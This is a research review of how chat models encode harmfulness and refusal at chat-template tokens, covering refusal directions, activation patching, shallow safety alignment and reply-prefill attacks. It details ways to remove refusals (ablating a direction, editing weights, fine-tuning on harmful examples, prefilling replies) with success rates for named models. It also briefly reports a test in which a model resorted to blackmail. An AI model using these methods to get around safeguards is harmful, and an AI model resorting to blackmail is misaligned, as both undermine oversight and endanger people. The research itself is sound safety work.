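Even the GPT-2 result is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the example problem, the question mark is the last token, so a model that reads its answer from the end of the prompt would need the answer there in late layers whatever the token was. Setting states to zero also puts the network in a condition that doesn't occur in normal use. At layer 4, GPT-2 did well when Chauhan and colleagues kept only the question mark, but badly when they zeroed only the full stops. Accuracy fell gradually as they restored more words. They suggest that the extra words dilute the question mark. If so, a state that is enough when all the others are zeroed may not be enough in an ordinary run.

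### More attention to function words does not help

If later tokens use information from summaries at delimiters, increasing their attention to delimiters might improve predictions. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this on small base models of up to 3.2 billion parameters. They added a constant to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in every head and layer. At the strongest setting, these tokens received 16% to 24% more attention.

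Predictions did not improve significantly in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B, gains at short distances roughly cancelled losses at longer ones. Llama-3.2-3B's predictions got worse, though that result comes from only two random seeds.

Adding new delimiters worked better. Dangal and Shakya inserted commas at approximate clause boundaries and compared them with random content words inserted at random positions. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas harmed the prediction of a target word about a quarter as much as the random words did. In Llama-3.2-3B, at 50 tokens, the commas moved the target word up the model's ranking of its vocabulary by an average of 3,294 places, compared with 280 for the random words. The commas' advantage could come partly from their placement, since the random words were not inserted at the same boundaries.

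They conclude that function words help through what their internal states contain and not through how much attention they receive. But information can leave a position only through attention, so attention must still be involved. The experiment rules out the simpler idea that more attention to these tokens means better use of them. The heads that use a comma's summary may already attend to it, and pushing every other head toward commas could interfere. The researchers also confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 or more. The conclusion fits well with the story experiment of Tigges and colleagues, in which changing only what the commas held, with attention weights fixed, cut the score gap between the right and wrong word by more than a third.

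Another of their tests seems to contradict the sentiment results. In each of three models, replacing the punctuation before a target word almost never hurt the prediction more than replacing the same number of content words. However, the replacement was a line break, which is also a delimiter and could have served the same function as the punctuation it replaced. Predicting words in Wikipedia articles may also depend less on a summary than judging a film review does.

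### What the assistant header contains in chat models

In a chat model, the assistant header is in the same position as the comma after "John hates parties". Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, measured what the header contains in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They computed a direction for each emotion by averaging the model's internal states over that emotion's stories and subtracting the average over all emotions. They then measured the model's internal state along these directions at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

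The researchers wrote eight prompts in which the user's mood should differ from the tone of a sensible reply, such as a cheerful announcement that the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. Readings at the colon barely correlated with those at a full stop near the end of the user's message (r = 0.11). They then let the model write 20 tokens of each reply and took readings there too. The emotions in the reply correlated more strongly with the readings at the colon (r = 0.87) than with those at the full stop (r = 0.59).

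In another prompt, the user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Changing one digit raised the dose from 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg. This increased the reading for "terrified" in the later layers, with the largest increase at the header.

Eight prompts is a small sample, and the comparison doesn't isolate what the template adds. All eight end with "What do you think?", so the full stop comes before the last instruction token, and the model may have begun preparing its tone at the question mark. In a separate transcript about taking up running again, the reading for "happy" rose at both the user's final question mark and the colon.

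The base model's readings at the same colon were similar to the finished model's, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Chat training mostly shifted the readings toward subdued emotions such as "brooding" and away from exuberant ones. The similarity fits the evidence from commas and field names, since a base model's training data includes plenty of dialogue in which a speaker's name and a colon come before a line of speech.

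Sofroniew and colleagues also show that the emotion directions affect behaviour. In one test scenario, an earlier version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs, and adding a small amount of the "desperate" direction raised this to 72%. But they added it throughout the test, not just at the colon, so the experiment doesn't show whether the emotions that can be read at the colon affect behaviour from there.

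Tone might be easy to read at the colon because the model is about to write its first word there, and an opening like "I'm concerned" sets the tone at once. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, therefore looked for things the first word does not reveal. They trained small neural-network probes on four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and their base versions. The targets included the length of the reply, the number of reasoning steps, which of four animals would appear in a story, and which option the model would choose after giving an explanation. They left out stories that named the animal in the first two words and replies that opened with the chosen option.

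The probes beat chance on all of these, even when trained on one dataset and tested on another. Length and number of steps were easiest to decode in the middle layers, and the animal and the chosen option in later layers. Probes on the base models, whose prompts ended in plain text such as "A:" or "Continuation:", also beat chance on animals and answers, but did worse on length than probes on the chat models.

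Some of the data came from states partway through a reply, so the overall scores do not measure the header alone. The researchers broke the results down by position for the choice of animal and for whether an answer would be correct. Accuracy was high at the start of the reply, fell in the middle and rose again toward the end.

A probe can easily beat chance here. A story about a pond makes a duck likely, so a probe that detected the pond would predict the duck even if the model had not yet chosen an animal. A better baseline would be a classifier given only the wording of the prompt, like the one that reached 80% in the study by Balp-Straffon and colleagues. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information affects what the model writes next.

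Neither study of chat models changed the header's state while leaving the rest of the prompt alone, as researchers have done for refusals. One could do this with the Tylenol prompts by copying the colon's state from the 8,000 mg prompt into a run of the 1,000 mg prompt and checking whether the reply expresses alarm. If it did, the model would be using the information at the colon. If the alarm faded after a sentence or so, that would suggest that the model was using the dose in the user's message to write the later words.

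## Where is the decision to refuse formed?

Refusals are easier to study than tone because they show up at once. A chat model that declines a request nearly always does so in its opening words, and each model has only a few stock openings. An experimenter can therefore change an internal state and check the probabilities for the first token of the reply, without generating any text. Arditi and colleagues built a score on this. For each model family they listed the tokens that begin a refusal (for Llama 3 just "I", as in "I cannot"), summed their probabilities at the end of the prompt, and took the log-odds:

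$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t, \qquad \text{refusal score} = \log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of refusal tokens and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$. A score of 0 means a 50% chance that the reply opens like a refusal, a score of 5 means about 99%, and a score of −5 means less than 1%.

### Finding the refusal direction

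Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions from safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Then, at every layer and position in the template region, they subtracted the mean activation on the harmless instructions from the mean on the harmful ones.

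To choose among these candidates, they took 32 more instructions of each kind and measured three things for each direction:

- the refusal score on harmful instructions when they ablated the direction
- the refusal score on harmless instructions when they added it
- how far ablation shifted the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions, measured as a KL divergence (zero means no change).

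They picked the direction whose ablation lowered the harmful score most, provided that adding it pushed the harmless score above 0 and that the KL divergence stayed below 0.1. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, which leaves 130 of the 160 candidates in Llama-3-8B. A direction that close to the output might just represent the word "I", in which case removing it would stop the model from writing that word without affecting refusal itself.

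The best direction in Llama-3-8B comes from layer 12 and position 23 of the numbered prompt, the end-of-turn marker right after the user's text. Ablating it lowered the average score on harmful instructions to −9.7, a refusal probability below 0.01%. Adding it raised the average on harmless instructions to 7.7, a probability above 99.9%. The best direction was also five tokens from the end in Llama-3-70B and Yi-6B. It was at the second-to-last token in Gemma-2B and at the last token in the other nine models. The search didn't always find a direction that worked well for both ablation and addition. In Llama-3-70B, adding the chosen direction raised the harmless score to only 0.13, or about a 53% chance of refusal.

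The researchers then tested each model's single direction by generating full replies. Ablating the direction effectively disabled refusal on 100 harmful instructions from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, while adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

The models remained about as capable after ablation, which suggests that it did not stop refusals by damaging them in general. Editing the weights of Llama-3-70B so that no layer could write to the direction changed its score from 79.9% to 79.8% on the knowledge test MMLU, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on the mathematics test GSM8K. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by 2.3 points. Several of that test's categories, such as misinformation and stereotypes, are close to topics that models refuse.

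The direction came from the template region, but the experiments don't show that the model decides to refuse there. The search covered only template positions, so it couldn't have found an equally good direction in the user's message. And because the interventions covered every position, we can't use them to determine which position mattered.

### One direction or several?

The vector at position 23 in layer 12 is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components at that position. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) counts $2l + 1$ such components below layer $l$. These are the embedding table plus one attention block and one MLP per layer, which makes 25 for layer 12. In that paper, steering the outputs of a subset of these components was enough to reproduce the effect of steering the whole sum.

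The computation can still be spread widely within that subset, because each attention block has many heads. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how much individual heads in OLMo-3-7B contribute to the refusal decision. The strongest head accounted for 11.7% of the total and the top ten for 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of what the network wrote at the template token where the decision appears. Many parts of the network can therefore contribute to a single direction.

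Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, question whether refusal has a single direction. Besides harmful requests, models decline requests that are incomplete, that need abilities they lack, or that treat them as human. The researchers computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts covering these cases and several kinds of harm. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, though some pairs were close to 0. The directions for harmful requests resembled one another more than they resembled the rest.

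Adding almost any of the directions had the same effect. In Gemma, steering along each of the 11 directions produced refusals on 92% to 100% of the prompts the model should refuse and 93% to 100% of those it should answer. Rates this close to 100% could hide differences between the directions. The one clear exception was in Qwen-7B, where the direction for incomplete requests left both rates at about 50%, their starting point by design.

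Ablation separated the directions much better. The table shows how many previously refused prompts each model stopped refusing, for five of the 12 ablated directions.

| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety prompts | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Requests for help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Harmless prompts that sound harmful | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
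| Prompts that treat the model as human | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| A mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Joad and colleagues interpret this as a shared core of refusal with other components around it. I would expect the method alone to produce some of the pattern, because a direction averaged over 32 prompts about crime represents crime as well as refusal, and mixing the sets averages the topics out. The low figures in the top row are also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that ablating the general safety direction makes safety refusals collapse. The table does support the claim that one well-chosen direction removes most refusals of every kind, though it leaves 13% to 30% of them in place.

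The directions differ more in how they make the model refuse. Steering along the direction for prompts that treat the model as human produces replies about not being human, while the direction for incomplete requests produces short expressions of confusion. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) finds a similar division in Gemma-2-9B, splitting its refusal direction into a component that makes the model talk about dangerous content and one that makes it deflect. The deflecting component has a detectable effect from layer 9 onward, and the content component only from layer 20. Removing the content component at layer 31 changed refusals from first-person statements such as "I cannot provide instructions" to third-person warnings about the request, so by that depth part of the apparent refusal direction concerns the wording of the reply.

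### Harmfulness at the request, refusal at the template

Any direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts has a more basic ambiguity. Chat models refuse nearly all the harmful prompts and answer nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference of means mixes whatever marks a request as harmful with whatever marks the coming reply as a refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished how models represent harmfulness from how they represent refusal. They first found that deleting all the template tokens after a harmful instruction made the model significantly less likely to refuse it. But without the template, a chat model may simply continue the user's text, so the drop alone is weak evidence that refusal forms at those tokens. It did give the researchers a reason to compare the last instruction token with the last template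 token (positions 22 and 27 in the numbered prompt).

To separate harmfulness from refusal, they collected harmful instructions that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. For each of these mistakes, they checked whether the model's internal state was closer to its states for harmful instructions it refused or to those for harmless instructions it answered.

| | Closest group at the last instruction token | Closest group at the last template token |
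|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless, but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds that hidden states at the last instruction token group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last template token group by whether the model is about to refuse. The paper also examines the neighbouring tokens, which in Llama 2 are all the template tokens and three tokens before them. The last instruction token was the only position where the states for both kinds of mistake, refusing harmless requests and accepting harmful ones, grouped by harmfulness in all the models.

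Zhao and colleagues point out another reading of the right-hand column. The model might represent harmfulness at both positions but get it wrong by the end of the template. It would then answer a harmful request because it represented the request as harmless. Grouping can't rule this out, since a mistaken judgment of harm and a decision to comply would put the state in the same place.

Zhao and colleagues therefore turned to steering. They computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the mean activation for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is only about 0.1, according to their conference slides. Steering along the harmfulness direction makes Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, as steering along the refusal direction does. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*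 also reports that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. Joad and colleagues found varied refusal directions, but much of that variety came from requests unrelated to harm.

Chat training seems to make an existing harmfulness direction more effective. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a research post that compares training checkpoints, found that directions from late in pretraining steer the finished chat model modestly, while directions from any stage after pretraining steer it much more.

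### The reply inversion task

Two directions that both cause refusals could still have the same underlying effect. In an ordinary chat, a model says "Sorry" whether it represents the request as harmful or is merely disposed to refuse. Distinguishing the two requires a prompt for which they would produce different responses.

Zhao and colleagues ask the model about a request described in the third person. In one of their slides, they tell the model that a user wants to make a cake, ask whether this could cause harm, and instruct it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harm and wording, because the model must use a word that normally opens a compliant reply for harmful requests and one that normally goes with refusing for harmless requests.

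Without steering, the model answers "No" for the cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". The unsteered model answers "Certainly" for a user who wants to make a bomb. Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changes this to "No".

The bomb example is stronger evidence about the refusal direction than the cake example. Steering toward refusal didn't change the answer about the cake, possibly because the steering had no effect. It did change the answer about the bomb, in the opposite direction from what a stronger impression of harm would produce. The harmfulness direction can't just make agreeable words more likely, because steering along it in ordinary chats makes the model decline.

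A LessWrong commenter, jamies, objected to how the researchers used the word "refusal". In the ordinary steering experiments, the refusal rate is the share of replies with phrases such as "Sorry". In the inversion task, it seemed to be the share of replies that answered "No". But "No" is a cooperative answer to the question, and a model that refused would decline to answer. If steering along the refusal direction mostly gives "No", one could say that the direction failed to produce a refusal, which would cast doubt on the claim that it mediates refusal.

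Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the plot shows the rate of "No" answers. They replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name for a direction that makes the model produce words that carry the meaning of refusal, and that the context determines which words. They granted that this may be shallower than what the commenter meant by a true refusal. They said that if the prompt did not demand "No" or "Certainly", the steered model could sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No".

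I think the objection applies to the name but not to the experiment, because the two directions push the answer opposite ways whatever they are called. It remains unclear whether the refusal direction represents declining a request or something closer to a negative opening. Gemma-7B's yoga reply doesn't settle this. It is a full refusal with a reason, but a fluent model that has started with "I am unable" will supply a reason on its own. The reason it gave was danger, so the direction from Arditi and colleagues may also contain some harmfulness, as one would expect from how they computed it.

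A later attempt to repeat the task had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson steered along a harmfulness direction and flipped 33% of the replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a stricter version, which matched the size of the added vectors and included random directions for comparison, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies in Llama and, if anything, pushed them toward "safe". The causal evidence is therefore less secure for Llama models than for Qwen, though this isn't strictly a failed replication, because Zhao and colleagues used different models. *HARC* (2026) builds on the distinction with a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together.

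### What refusal draws on

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, something has to connect them. Reblitz-Richardson asked whether refusal uses only a narrow signal of harm or the model's broader grasp of right and wrong. The experiment used pairs of closely matched requests with opposite moral verdicts, and copied part of the model's internal state on one request into its run on the other. The copied part was limited to a few directions that separate moral text from neutral text, and the experiment measured how much of the full effect remained.

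In OLMo-3-7B, 16 moral directions carried 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgment but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction carried about as much of the effect on refusal (33%). Most of what affects refusal in OLMo therefore lies outside the moral directions, and the part inside them seems to represent only harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions carried 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment. The contrast between the two models is tentative, because the OLMo comparison uses only 42 pairs and the confidence interval for the difference between judgment and refusal includes zero.

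The study also measured how much the states at the handover from prompt to reply vary across prompts, using the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent dimensions along which the states differ. The ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models, compared with more than 33 at content words in the three models for which that figure was reported. Reblitz-Richardson describes this as a bottleneck through which the decision passes. But some of the narrowness must come from the template, because the handover token is the same in every prompt, while differences between content words would by themselves make the states vary more.

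### Attention that moves to the template

These findings don't establish that the reply depends on the template tokens. The refusal that can be read at the last template token might be a by-product of computing the reply's first word there, with the other template positions playing no part. Leong and colleagues tested for this dependence directly in six chat models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

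They started with where the final position looks. For a head $h$ in layer $\ell$, let $A^{\ell,h,j}_{T,i}$ be the attention weight from the last prompt position $T$ to position $i$ in example $j$. Summing over a region $R$ and averaging over all $N$ examples gives the attention that the region receives:

$$\alpha_R^{\pm}(\ell,h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i \in R} A^{\ell,h,j,\pm}_{T,i}$$

The plus sign stands for harmless prompts and the minus sign for harmful ones. The attention shift is the difference between them:

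$$\delta_R(\ell,h) = \alpha_R^{-}(\ell,h) - \alpha_R^{+}(\ell,h)$$

Suppose an attention head puts 0.2 of its attention on the template region for harmless prompts and 0.6 for harmful ones (invented numbers). Its shift for the template region is 0.4. The attention weights from any position add up to one, so the head must put 0.4 less on other tokens, most likely those in the user's instruction.

In all six models, the distribution of shifts toward the template region had a longer positive tail, so some heads moved much more attention there when the request was harmful. The distribution for the instruction region had a longer negative tail, which is largely the same finding.

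Head 21 in layer 17 of Llama-3-8B shows such a shift. At the final line break before the reply, it attends to the word "tea" in a harmless prompt, but to the word "assistant" in the header when the prompt is harmful.

That could mean that the head reads a warning signal stored at "assistant". It could equally mean that the head usually retrieves the topic of the answer, but when the model is going to refuse, no topic is needed and the head attends by default to a token that has little effect. The attention weights look the same in both cases.

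### Replacing what the final position can copy

To find out whether the template region supplies anything that matters, Leong and colleagues changed its contents. They needed a quick measure of refusal, so they took the difference of means between harmless and harmful prompts at the last layer and last position, and projected each new state onto it:

$$m(x) = x_T^{L} \cdot d^{+}$$

Here $x_T^L$ is the last-layer state at the final position and $d^{+}$ points from harmful to harmless. A higher $m$ suggests that the model is more likely to comply. This compliance score classified held-out prompts as harmful or harmless with 98.7% accuracy, averaged over the models.

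They then ran a harmful prompt and replaced some of its value vectors with those from a harmless prompt of the same length. They did this at either the instruction positions or the template positions, leaving the other region unchanged. They excluded the last template position because the score is read there, so a change to that state could raise the score without passing through attention. To rank the heads, they first patched both regions together in one head at a time. They then patched more and more heads, starting with the most important.

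Patching the template region in a small number of heads raised the compliance score substantially, while patching the instruction region in the same heads had little effect. In most of the models, a large gap remained even as more heads were patched.

The arithmetic of attention explains how this can happen. Replacing the values in region $R$ changes a head's output at the last position by

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{head}_T = \sum_{i \in R} a_{Ti}\,(v_i^{\text{harmless}} - v_i^{\text{harmful}})$$

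Patching a position changes a head's output only if the head attends to that position and the value vector there differs between the two prompts. For example, a hypothetical head might put 0.7 of its attention on "assistant" and 0.1 on the harmful word. If the value vector at each carries one unit of a refusal signal in the harmful run and none in the harmless run, patching the template removes 0.7 units and patching the instruction removes 0.1. A template patch can therefore have the largest effect in the heads that moved their attention to the template.

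It also follows that the template tokens hold information about the request. The word "assistant" and the header markers are the same in both prompts, so swapping their vectors would change nothing unless the vectors differed. This rules out the idea that the template is only a default place for attention to go, at least for the heads that raised the score.

This result tests only one of the two routes by which the instruction normally affects the reply. The last position can attend to the instruction directly, or the template tokens can absorb information from it and pass that on. Patching the instruction in this experiment changes only the direct route, because positions 23 to 26 keep the values already computed from the harmful request. If those positions were recomputed, the changed instruction would change them too. So the model still relies on the user's words, but mostly through a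 summary in the template region.

The compliance score separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, but in these prompts, as in the training data of Arditi and colleagues, harm and refusal almost always occur together. A score that tracked only the topic of the request, not the model's reply, could therefore reach 98.7% accuracy. The four groups of Zhao and colleagues would make a better test, because a real compliance score should be high for harmful prompts that the model answers. In the score's favour, Leong and colleagues also made models comply with harmful requests by patching template positions throughout the reply.

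A small observation by Arditi and colleagues suggests the opposite. In Qwen-1.8B, the eight heads that write most strongly to the refusal direction at the last token normally attend to the instruction, not to the template, so the direct route seems to matter in this model. Leong and colleagues tested six models, none of them from the Qwen family. The difference could therefore come from the model family, the small size of Qwen-1.8B, or the methods, since Arditi and colleagues ranked heads by what they write, while Leong and colleagues replaced what heads copy.

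### Two requests, step by step

The questions "How do I make a cake?" and "How do I make a bomb?" have seven tokens each, so they fit positions 16 to 22 of the numbered Llama 3 prompt. No one has traced this pair through a single model, so the account below combines results from several studies, and its steps are only as certain as those results.

The two prompts are identical up to position 20, so the network's vectors at those positions are identical too. The prompts first differ at position 21, where one has "cake" and the other has "bomb". At position 22, the question mark's state falls in the harmless group for the cake prompt and in the harmful group for the bomb prompt. Nothing at this position determines whether the model will refuse, since the state still looks harmful for harmful requests that a model answers by mistake.

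By layer 12, the bomb prompt's vector at the end-of-turn marker (position 23) lies much further along the refusal direction than the cake prompt's. Joad and colleagues ran their own search and chose the same layer and token for ablation in Llama-3-8B, so the choice is less likely to be an accident of one dataset.

The decision also becomes hard to undo in the middle layers, according to Reblitz-Richardson, who swapped states between closely matched requests in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 16, inserting the state from the more harmful request raised the refusal signal in 81% of 36 pairs, but inserting the state from the less harmful request lowered it in only 51%, no better than chance. In earlier layers, from 8 to 14, the swap toward harmless had a consistent effect. In OLMo-3, the decision did not become hard to undo at the corresponding layer.

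At position 27, the final line break, the model computes the first word of the reply. If the two questions behave like the published example, head 21 in layer 17 attends to "cake" for the cake question and to "assistant" for the bomb question. For the cake question, other heads presumably supply the information needed for an answer. For the bomb question, heads that attend to the header bring in the information stored there, the state moves along the refusal direction, and "I" becomes the most likely first word, followed by "cannot".

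For this pair, the patching result means that replacing the values at positions 23 to 26 in the bomb prompt with those from the cake prompt lets much less of the refusal signal reach the last position, even though "bomb" is still in the text. Replacing only the values at positions 16 to 22 leaves the information from "bomb" in the header.

### Longer prompts and reasoning models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short, single-turn requests. The harmful instructions in JailbreakBench and the harmless ones in Alpaca are typically about a sentence long and openly state their purpose. A five-token template region can plausibly summarise a sentence. It is less clear whether it does the same for a ten-page document with one harmful paragraph, or for a request that becomes harmful only in light of an earlier turn. In a multi-turn conversation, an earlier assistant header could already contain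 a judgment about part of the conversation, and none of these experiments has tested what happens to that judgment.

The decision to refuse is harder to locate in reasoning models, because they write at length between the header and the answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested steering on 100 harmful instructions that such models refused. When the researchers added a direction to steer the model toward complying but kept its original reasoning, that reasoning partly counteracted the steering. Steering worked better when the model could write new reasoning with the direction added. To measure the effect of the text alone, they also gave the unsteered model reasoning it had written while steered. They conclude that refusal depends jointly on the residual stream and the written reasoning.

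Reblitz-Richardson used a prefill to change gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. An opening analysis that presented a harmless request as suspect led the model to refuse in 7 of 7 cases. An analysis that excused a request it normally refused led it to comply in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 when repeated. The samples are tiny, but in these cases text added after an unchanged prompt and template changed the outcome.

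## How shallow is safety that depends on the template?

Safety training can be shallow in two ways. A model's refusals may depend on a single part of the prompt, the template region, and fail when something disturbs the model's states there. They may also depend on the first few tokens of the reply, so that the model refuses reliably at the start of an answer but seldom stops once it has begun to comply.

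Both kinds of dependence apply at position 27 of the numbered prompt, the last template token, where the model picks the first word of the reply. If the reply opens with "I cannot", an ordinary refusal follows, but if it opens with "Sure", the model has to continue the beginning of a helpful answer.

Safety could depend on the template without depending on the first words of the reply, or the reverse. A model might compute at the template tokens whether a request is harmful and keep attending to the result throughout the reply, in which case a compliant first word would have little effect. Another model might choose its first word by attending directly to the user's message, hardly using the template, and still be unable to stop after a compliant start.

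### Where base and chat models differ

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave the dependence on the first reply tokens its name, shallow safety alignment, and measured it one token at a time. They took 330 harmful instructions from the safety benchmark HEx-PHI and collected a harmful answer to each from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked. They then gave a base model and its chat version the same instruction, followed by the first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer, and compared the two predictions for token $k$:

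$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer before token $k$, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The result is the KL divergence between the two predictions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two tokens are possible at each position. At the start of the reply, the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 60% and "I" 40%, while the chat model gives them 1% and 99%. The divergence is 0.86. Ten tokens into the harmful answer, the base model splits its prediction 65% to 35% and the chat model 70% to 30%, so the divergence falls to 0.006.

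Qi and colleagues compared a chat model with its base model in each of the Llama 2 and Gemma families. In both pairs, the two models' predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later. Training had changed how the chat models begin a reply to a harmful request, but it had little effect on their predictions deep inside a harmful answer.

A change at the opening is enough to pass an ordinary safety test. The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ is a product:

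$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is close to zero even when the second factor is 1. The base model can supply the rest of the refusal. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot".

Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples undid its safety training, raising its share of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The fine-tuning also changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of its replies.

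The token-by-token curve covers only harmful answers, which weakens it as a measure of safety. Chat training also changes how a model opens harmless answers, so some of the early peak may have nothing to do with refusal. Later in an answer, the preceding text narrows down the next token, which would bring the predictions of any two competent models closer together. Repeating the measurement on harmless requests would show how much of the pattern is specific to safety.

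### Refusal after a bad start

Prefilling the reply is a behavioural test of the same idea. When Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model gave harmful content in 42.1% of cases. Ten tokens raised this to 51.5% and 40 tokens to 57.0%, so most of the increase comes from the first five tokens. The base model gave harmful content in 68.6% of cases without a prefill, so by 40 tokens the chat model had lost most of its safety advantage over the base model.

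People who use a chatbot through its website usually can't write the start of its reply. But a bad start can also occur by chance, because software normally samples each token from the model's probabilities. Qi and colleagues sampled under many settings and obtained harmful replies from the same model for 54.9% of the instructions.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested newer models with much longer prefills. They prefilled up to 2,500 tokens of harmful answers from a deliberately misaligned model, then checked whether the tested model refused within the next 50 tokens. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, a 25-token prefill cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, including in OpenAI's gpt-oss. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens and dropped toward 0% to 15% as the prefills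 grew.

These refusal rates probably overstate the harm. Zhang and colleagues measured refusal by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so a reply that drifted into harmless generalities would count as a failure to refuse. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each reply was harmful.

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) compared 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters. They wrote short passages that accept the task and promise to carry it out, and placed the same text on either side of the template region. At the end of the user's message, the text raised the share of unsafe replies by an average of 5.0 percentage points without reasoning and 2.8 points with reasoning. At the start of the model's turn, it raised the share by 41.4 and 34.6 points. For Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, the share rose from 0.6% to 96.5%.

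Reasoning sometimes restored safe behavior. gpt-oss-120b gave unsafe replies to 35.2% of the AdvBench requests when the stronger version of the text was at the start of its final answer, but to 0% when the text was at the start of its reasoning. When nine reasoning models received the text at the start of their reasoning on another benchmark, SorryBench, an automated judge rated an average of 26.0% of their reasoning passages unsafe but only 16.6% of their answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the judge somewhat over-flags reasoning that merely discusses a harmful topic, so the models may have recovered less often than these figures suggest.

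They also tested commercial models on AdvBench:

| Model | Unsafe replies, request alone | Unsafe replies, with the added assistant text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The high figures are easier to interpret than the low ones. Li and colleagues sent the text to GPT-5.2 as an assistant message, which OpenAI's software may have treated as a finished turn. If so, the model would have started a new reply after a fresh header instead of continuing the bad start. Grok's service returned errors from a separate safety system, so its result doesn't measure the model alone.

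Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best evidence that a frontier model can resist prefills, because its interface did support them. But the prefilled text expressed only willingness to comply, whereas Zhang and colleagues prefilled Claude Sonnet 4 with harmful content, so Sonnet 4.5 might still have failed their test. Neither study covers the flagship models that the developers have released since.

### The harmfulness signal under attack

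A prefill acts after the template region, but many other attacks act before it, through the wording of the user's message. Leong and colleagues examined how such attacks affect the template states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At every layer and template position, they built a difference-of-means probe from plain harmful and harmless requests. They ran the model on harmful requests disguised by common attacks and counted how many states each probe classified as harmful.

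Successful attacks lowered this share at every template position. They differed most clearly from failed attacks at the end of the template region, from the word "assistant" to the final line break. There, in failed attacks, the share of states that looked harmful was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle layers and levelled off near its value for undisguised harmful requests. In successful attacks, it rose only modestly. The difference continued at the first token of the reply, where the signal soon peaked and stayed high in failed attacks but fell and stayed low in successful ones.

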